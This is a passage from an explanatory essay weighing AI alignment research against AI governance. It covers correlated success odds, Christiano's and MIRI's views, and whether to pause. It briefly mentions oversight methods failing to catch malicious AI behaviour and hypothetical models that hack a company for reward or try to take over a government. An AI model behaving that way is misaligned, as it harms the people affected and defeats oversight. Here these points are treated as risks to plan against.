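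If five projects each have a 10% chance of success, the figure Christiano gives for ARC, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how correlated they are. It is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, if they are independent, and 10% if they are fully correlated, so that they all succeed or all fail. Most real cases lie between these, and a shared obstacle is a simple way to model them. In each row of the table, every project still has a 10% chance of success overall.

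| Chance that a shared obstacle defeats all five | Chance of each project if it does not | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% |
| 80% | 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

There are good reasons to expect the agendas to share obstacles. Eliciting latent knowledge and debate both struggle where nobody can tell which answer is right. All five agendas also have the same deadline, the arrival of very capable AI. Christiano sees shared obstacles in companies' current methods too. He calls attempts to make good behaviour carry over from training "very correlated with one another", and thinks methods for catching malicious behaviour may fail together once people can no longer recognise it even when somebody points it out.

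Neither 41% nor 10% is a forecast. The 10% is assumed, each agenda would have its own figure, and one success might not be enough to make AI safe. The table is more useful for deciding what to add. A sixth project that faces the same obstacle as the other five adds little. Governance faces different obstacles, mainly competition between companies and countries, so it could add more than another research project with the same chance of success. That advantage shrinks if the main obstacle is a lack of time, which affects both.

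### People who are pessimistic about both

If the parity argument works, it removes one reason for preferring research, but other reasons still bear on the choice between research and governance. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a 2024 post addressed to effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible), gives two reasons to favor governance. The first is that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, which brings the danger closer. The history of ChatGPT supports this. The second is that the most advanced models are inside a few companies, so outsiders can do less technical work. This reason is weaker now that a few outside evaluators work inside the companies, though at most dozens of people have that access.

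MIRI's leaders are about as pessimistic as anyone about both technical alignment and governance. When they announced their shift to policy work in January 2024, they thought it was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan they knew of. Their hope in governance had grown a little during 2023 because the public and politicians took the risk of extinction more seriously than they had expected. By the end of 2024, according to the LessWrong post about governance, MIRI thought an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

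Soares and Yudkowsky don't think people should attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would use a halt to look for ways to make people smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the people who resulted. This could take decades. One MIRI staff member dissented in the announcement itself, arguing that research remained the organisation's greater strength beyond the short term.

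Christiano doubts that uncontrollable AI can be delayed for decades. Even after dramatic evidence of severe risk, he thinks a four-year delay would be very challenging and less likely than not. He also doubts that watching today's methods fail would show people how to fix them. He thinks a model that hacks a company to earn a reward and a model that tries to take over a government differ mainly in capability, so researchers would learn little from the second that they hadn't learned from the first. This is part of his case for preparing a backup now. He still spends one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI.

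The two sides differ most over the methods that companies already use. Christiano thinks there is a 70–80% chance that these could, in principle, keep working until broadly superhuman AI. He told a commenter who questioned this that he meant only that people could get competitive work from an AI system without it taking over. He thinks companies could push the methods much harder than they do, and he called this one of the main arguments against a project like his own. Someone who shares that view will value even a few months' delay, because companies could use the time to apply what they know. MIRI's leaders give current methods almost no chance, so they see value only in a long halt. Neither plan works if MIRI is right about alignment and Christiano is right about delay.

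*AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a halt like the one MIRI supports could also stall alignment research if researchers need capable models to make progress. But a halt on more powerful systems would still let them study existing ones, which would give them enough material for a long time, since ARC can't yet fully explain a network with 432 weights.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a significant effort to slow AI down but rejects the advice to give up technical work for it. It argues that even people who expect alignment to be difficult should put serious effort into making AI systems safe, especially any that will do alignment research themselves. A made-up example shows how the two kinds of work can depend on each other. Suppose a research programme has a 10% chance of success in the time available, or 30% if governments secure a delay, and the chance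 of a delay is 20%. The overall chance of success is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%. The possibility of a delay adds 4 points, but it would add nothing if nobody kept the research going.
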